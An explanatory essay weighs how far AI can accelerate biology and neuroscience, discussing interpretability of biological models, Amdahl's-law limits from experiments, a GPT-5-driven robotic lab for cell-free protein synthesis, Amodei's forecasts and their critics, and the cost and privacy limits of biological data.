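If a model predicts biological data well, it may contain knowledge that its developers lack. Researchers can look for that knowledge in two main ways. They can change the input and see how the prediction changes, as Google DeepMind did when it altered the DNA letters around a leukaemia mutation one at a time. They can also examine the numbers the model computes on the way to its prediction.

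The second approach usually requires another program, because each of those numbers tends to respond to several unrelated things. One such program, a sparse autoencoder, is a small network that rewrites the numbers as a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate a feature to see what they have in common. This is how Evo 2's developers found that the model represents the boundaries of a gene's coding sections, although nobody had labelled them in its training data.

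That result shows that a model can learn real biology from DNA alone. But biologists recognized the features by comparing them with what they already knew, so it is not a new discovery about DNA. A feature that represented something unknown would be harder to interpret. Researchers would have to decide what experiment could test it and rule out that it reflected a quirk of the training data. A feature can also be active in the right places without the model using it to make its prediction, just as a transistor's activity can follow a pixel's brightness without controlling it.

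Changing a model's input has come closer to producing new findings. The leukaemia analysis mostly recovered a known mechanism, but AlphaGenome's prediction about the DNM1 epilepsy variant was new, and experiments confirmed it. This result came from the model's predictions and didn't require understanding its internal workings.

In neuroscience, researchers used the model of the mouse's visual cortex as a measuring instrument. They compared its descriptions of neurons with separate data on the neurons' wiring and found that neurons with similar responses connect more often.

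### Is prediction without explanation a discovery?

Scientists already honour some predictions that lack explanations. AlphaFold earned its developers a Nobel Prize by predicting the shapes of proteins, although it does not describe how a chain moves as it folds. A protein's shape is a fact, and finding a new fact is surely one kind of discovery. The 2007 association between FTO and obesity was also a discovery, even though nobody could explain it.

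The argument for seeking explanations as well as patterns is that an explanation can apply where there are no data yet. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram trained small neural networks on part of a curve like the motion of a weight on a spring. They reproduced that part well but failed to continue it, and longer training and larger networks did not fix this. A physicist who knew the law governing the spring could have continued the curve indefinitely.

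In another test, Wolfram used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. He trained a network on 32 million examples to predict what came next. It did well where the pattern was simple, but produced only a rough likeness where it was complicated. He argues that some processes have no shortcut, so even someone who knows the rule must work through every step. His networks were small, and one had only about 800,000 adjustable numbers, so these results are weak evidence about what a much larger model could learn. Their failures still illustrate how a model can fit its data closely without finding the rule behind them.

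Improving a model's predictions can make it less useful for studying causes. Protein language models, which learn from chains of amino acids, score mutations much as DNA language models do. Brandes reports that beyond a certain size, they get worse at predicting mutations' effects. One possible reason is that a large model can memorize which sequences belong to which branches of the evolutionary tree. This helps it guess the next amino acid but doesn't help it predict what a mutation would do.

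It may be unreasonable, however, to expect every discovery to come with an explanation that people can follow. The simulated microprocessor predicts what will happen if any transistor fails, and a similar ability to predict failures in a brain would be enormously valuable even if nobody could summarize why they happen. Likewise, a model of fat cells that reliably predicted the result of editing any letter of DNA would contain knowledge about causes, even if no biologist could put it into words. Such a model would need to predict the results of changes that nobody had made before, which is a much harder test than predicting more data of the kind it was trained on.

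Doctors have long accepted that a treatment causes an effect without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They could be confident that it worked because they had given it to patients. Observing that two genetic variants and a disease tend to occur together provides weaker evidence of cause.

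## How much do experiments and data collection limit the pace?

Doctors could trust aspirin because they had tried it on patients, but testing takes time. People who argue that AI would dominate genetics and neuroscience assume that such delays matter little and that the main limit on progress in these fields is data analysis.

### What faster analysis could achieve

If AI speeds up only the analysis, the time taken by the other work limits how much faster the whole project can go, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. Suppose analysis takes a fifth of a project's time, experiments take the rest, and AI does the analysis 100 times as fast. The project then runs only about 1.25 times as fast. If AI also halves the time the experiments take, the project runs about 2.5 times as fast. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to cut experimental time to about an eighth. These shares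 are illustrative, and real ones vary a great deal between projects.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same reasoning to different sciences. In pure mathematics, where experiments cost almost nothing, he guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up 90% of the bottleneck, so AI could plausibly speed the field up tenfold. He adds that these shares might change once AI becomes capable enough.

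Connectome mapping is one part of neuroscience where analysis does take most of the effort. The MICrONS team cut and imaged its piece of mouse brain in under seven months, but correcting the rest of the map by hand would take over 1,600 person-years. If analysis took 95% of the time in such a project and AI did it 100 times as fast, the whole project would run about 17 times as fast. Imaging would then become the bottleneck. The team needed five microscopes for six months, so a whole mouse brain, which is several hundred times larger, would take roughly a thousand microscope-years.

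Other laboratories also seem to lose much time to analysis. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that both institutes are using agents built on Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch research over years. However, a partnership announcement does not measure how much time the agents save.

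### Would greater intelligence make experiments faster?

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argue that slow experiments are a weaker obstacle than they seem. They were defending the idea that an AI able to understand its own design could soon far surpass human intelligence. One objection was that such an AI would have to wait for experiments, just as human researchers do.

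They begin by observing that research is short of able scientists. They think it would be an implausible coincidence if experiments had also reached their physical speed limit at the same time. They find it far more likely that, if the world had twice as many scientists, some of the extra ones would invent faster ways to do experiments. The real limit must then lie further off, and a more intelligent AI could get closer to it. For example, they suggest that an AI might not have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, because a clever experiment on a tiny scale could yield the same information sooner.

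This argument has some historical support. Geneticists once altered genes one at a time, and can now alter thousands in one dish of cells. But the coincidence is less strange than it sounds, because a research field includes many different steps. A mouse's pregnancy already runs at its natural speed, while analysis of the results may be delayed until a skilled person is free. The argument also shows only that some experiments could be faster, not how much faster.

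Loosemore and Goertzel also point out that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of research staff, not that nature is too slow. But drug companies now make a complaint much like the one about nature. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, a participant who works on machine learning for drugs near the clinical stage says the industry rarely lacks interesting ideas, but testing each one is enormously expensive.

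### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows how much automation can already do. They used GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, to look for cheaper ways of making proteins without living cells. In this method, called cell-free protein synthesis, scientists break cells open and mix the contents with DNA, salts, a source of energy and other ingredients. The ingredients interact, so the best recipe is hard to guess.

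*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments. In each round, GPT-5 designed sets of recipes and a program rejected any that the robots could not carry out. The robots then filled plates of 384 tiny wells, testing 78 recipes four times on each plate. The recipes made a protein that glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from its brightness. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round.

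The six rounds tested 29,527 recipes in six months, and the whole project tested about 36,000. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published method, which cost $698 a gram. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells an improved mix.

People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When early results varied too much between repeats, they changed some of the solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Before the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper describing the best published method. Performance then jumped, but the better DNA and extract arrived at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed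 to GPT-5 alone.

The comparison with the earlier method has weaknesses too. The $422 figure comes from reactions that people ran by hand in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. In the robots' plates, the same recipe yielded less than a tenth as much protein. The $698 figure comes from another group's published results. The team could isolate GPT-5's contribution by running the older recipe with the improved extract and giving an ordinary optimization program the same number of plates.

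Smith and colleagues also tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins. They detected nine, but only six in amounts large enough to see in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the savings apply to one protein so far and that the work needed experienced people.

Loosemore and Goertzel could still cite the schedule in their favor. Most reactions took about 20 hours, so six rounds in sequence would need only about five days if every plate in a round ran at once. The project took six months, which suggests that the reactions themselves did little to limit its pace. More machines and fewer technical problems could have made it much faster. It still would not have been cheap, because ingredients and disposable supplies, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory.

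### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

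Amodei bases his forecast on AI acting as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods. He calls it a misconception to think of AI in biology as a tool for analysing data. In terms of Amdahl's law, he expects AI to speed up the experimental work as well as the analysis.

His main argument is that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of his examples are tools, such as gene editing, DNA sequencing and better microscopes. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. A small number of people make most of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general gene-editing tool.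 And successful projects often had little money.

These reasons are suggestive, but they all come from looking back at successes. Many small, clever projects failed and get little attention. Scientists with one famous discovery also find it easier to get money and staff for the next, so repeated success is not purely due to skill. Some of CRISPR's 25-year delay was spent on experiments to find out what it did in bacteria. If exactly half of all progress sped up tenfold while the rest continued at its old rate, the total would rise only 5.5-fold. To reach tenfold overall, Amodei also needs his claim that most other progress follows from the big discoveries.

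He is more careful about limits than his critics sometimes suggest. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of living things, human rules and the laws of physics. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

### Steps that are hard to shorten

When each experiment depends on the last, a project has a minimum length:

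minimum time = (number of rounds that must follow one another) × (time per round)

More laboratories can run more experiments in each round, but they cannot start the second round before the first has finished. Six rounds of a 20-hour reaction take five days. Laboratory mice live two to three years, so six rounds of a lifespan study would take 12 to 18 years.

People age far more slowly than mice, so testing whether a drug extends human life could take decades. Amodei wants a reliable biological marker of ageing that changes soon after treatment, so that researchers needn't wait that long. AI could help find one, for example by comparing old blood samples with records of how long the donors lived. But a marker that predicts death may not cause it, and a drug could improve the marker without extending life. To rule that out, researchers would have to give such a drug to animals or people at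 least once and wait to see whether they lived longer.

A mouse generation takes about ten weeks, and combining altered versions of several genes by breeding can take most of a year. Researchers can now edit several genes at once in a fertilized egg, which removes some of those generations, but pregnancy still takes three weeks. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves used pregnancy as an example of a process that extra workers can't speed up.

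Development is hard to speed up as well. Human neurons grown in a dish take months to mature, and a child's brain takes about two decades. Researchers who scan 9-year-olds to find out which brain features precede depression at 19 will have to wait ten years, unless an earlier study collected the right measurements.

Clinical trials may be easier to shorten. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since researchers need large trials to detect small benefits. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, as in genetic studies, so a drug that works four times as well needs about a sixteenth as many. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months.

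Those trials could finish quickly partly because many unvaccinated volunteers soon caught the virus. Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, begins to change the brain 15 to 20 years before it affects memory. Even a perfect drug that stopped the process from starting might therefore have no visible effect on memory for more than a decade. Here too, a marker shown to predict later memory loss could shorten trials by many years.

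Neuroscientists also have limited access to living human brains. Surgeons insert electrodes only for a medical reason, such as finding the source of epileptic seizures, and they choose the location to suit the patient. Researchers can ask these patients to look at pictures while the electrodes record, but they can't move the electrodes to a region they would rather study or recruit thousands of healthy volunteers for surgery. Optogenetics, which makes neurons fire by shining light on them, usually requires adding a gene to the neurons, so researchers use it almost entirely in animals. New tools could improve access, but each would need safety tests before wide use in people.

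### Forecasts and doubts since 2024

Amodei has repeated his forecast several times. At Davos in January 2025, he said that the physical world and human institutions would hold AI back most, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). A year later, in *The adolescence of technology* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could also take much longer.

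By July 2026, Dario Amodei had conceded that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. He attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In August he said he expected early signs of progress from Anthropic's work in biology and medicine within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

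His statement in November was bolder. NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?* quotes him as saying he thinks cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028 and then needs 5 to 10 years, the work would finish between 2032 and 2038, so the new deadline leaves little room for delay. The 2024 essay was also more cautious about the diseases themselves, allowing that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

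Demis Hassabis has gone further, predicting that AI could compress a decade of drug research and development into weeks. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, calls such timelines "complete BS". He says his company reviewed about 50 AI companies and found none that had independently produced a working drug. Amodei and Leiden both run companies with a stake in the answer, and Leiden's evidence covers past systems, not the future ones in Amodei's forecast.

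Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 12 years, according to NDTV Profit. Suppose trials and approval take 7 of 11 years. If AI did all the earlier work overnight, the drug would arrive about 1.6 times as fast. The number of new drugs could grow by much more if AI supplied many more good candidates and companies found the money and patients to test them.

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) point out in *Could AI slow science?* that the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, while studies suggest that breakthroughs have not kept up. They call this the production-progress paradox, and they worry that AI could make it worse by helping scientists write more papers and use software they don't fully understand. Individual scientists might benefit even if science as a whole did not.

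Candidate-gene research on depression shows how publishing more papers can slow a field's progress. An AI system that helped geneticists write such papers ten times as fast would only have made the problem worse. This paradox is a reason to doubt that more output simply leads to more progress, but it doesn't imply that AI must slow science down, since the field did recover.

The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* likewise argues that the main bottleneck isn't technological. It cites a 2015 survey in which 69% of American scientists said projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares the present with the productivity paradox, the long delay between the spread of computers and a visible rise in economic productivity. If the comparison holds, a slow start would be weak evidence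 against large gains later.

### The cost and control of data

AI can't analyse measurements that nobody has made. Amodei accepts this, and says that biology lacks clear, unambiguous data more than it lacks data in general. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to his essay, doubts that biology has the high-quality datasets needed to use a superintelligent AI to its full potential. Its example is that researchers can't reliably predict whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein when they give it a gene from a small plant. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* says that AlphaFold could learn from the Protein Data Bank, but that there is no equivalent for cancer.

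Collecting such data can be very expensive. At $1,000 an hour for a scanner, scanning a million people for an hour each would cost $1 billion, not including staff. Even then, the scans would probably predict mental health poorly.

Privacy concerns limit the use of existing human data. Removing a person's name does not make a genome anonymous, because the sequence can identify the person and reveal relatives. UK Biobank therefore reviews researchers' applications and has them analyse its genome sequences on its own cloud platform. Access agreements for such collections generally forbid researchers to share records with outsiders, so a geneticist can't simply upload the genomes to a commercial chatbot.

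These rules hinder simple statistics less than neural networks. In a genome-wide study, each group can analyse its own participants and share only the estimated effect of each variant and its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The groups then combine their estimates:

combined effect = (w₁β₁ + w₂β₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Each weight w is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. If one group finds an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and another finds 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, the weights are 100 and 25 and the combined effect is 0.24. The groups can combine their results this way without sharing anyone's genome. A neural network that looks for interactions between variants, however, usually has to train on individual genomes. Its developers can send the network to each collection in turn, but they must make sure it doesn't memorize people's records.

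Private companies control some of the largest collections. When the consumer genetics company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its assets included data from about 15 million customers. Illumina's own atlas of experiments helped it win the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, although the runner-up used only public data. Public archives such as the Protein Data Bank let anyone compete, but they depend on laboratories sharing results that are expensive to produce.

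AI companies are starting to produce biological data themselves. Anthropic is hiring biologists and building its own laboratories, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). This fits Amodei's view that AI will speed up biology by doing experiments as well as analysing them. The company will also have to pay for cells, chemicals and equipment, and wait for the results.
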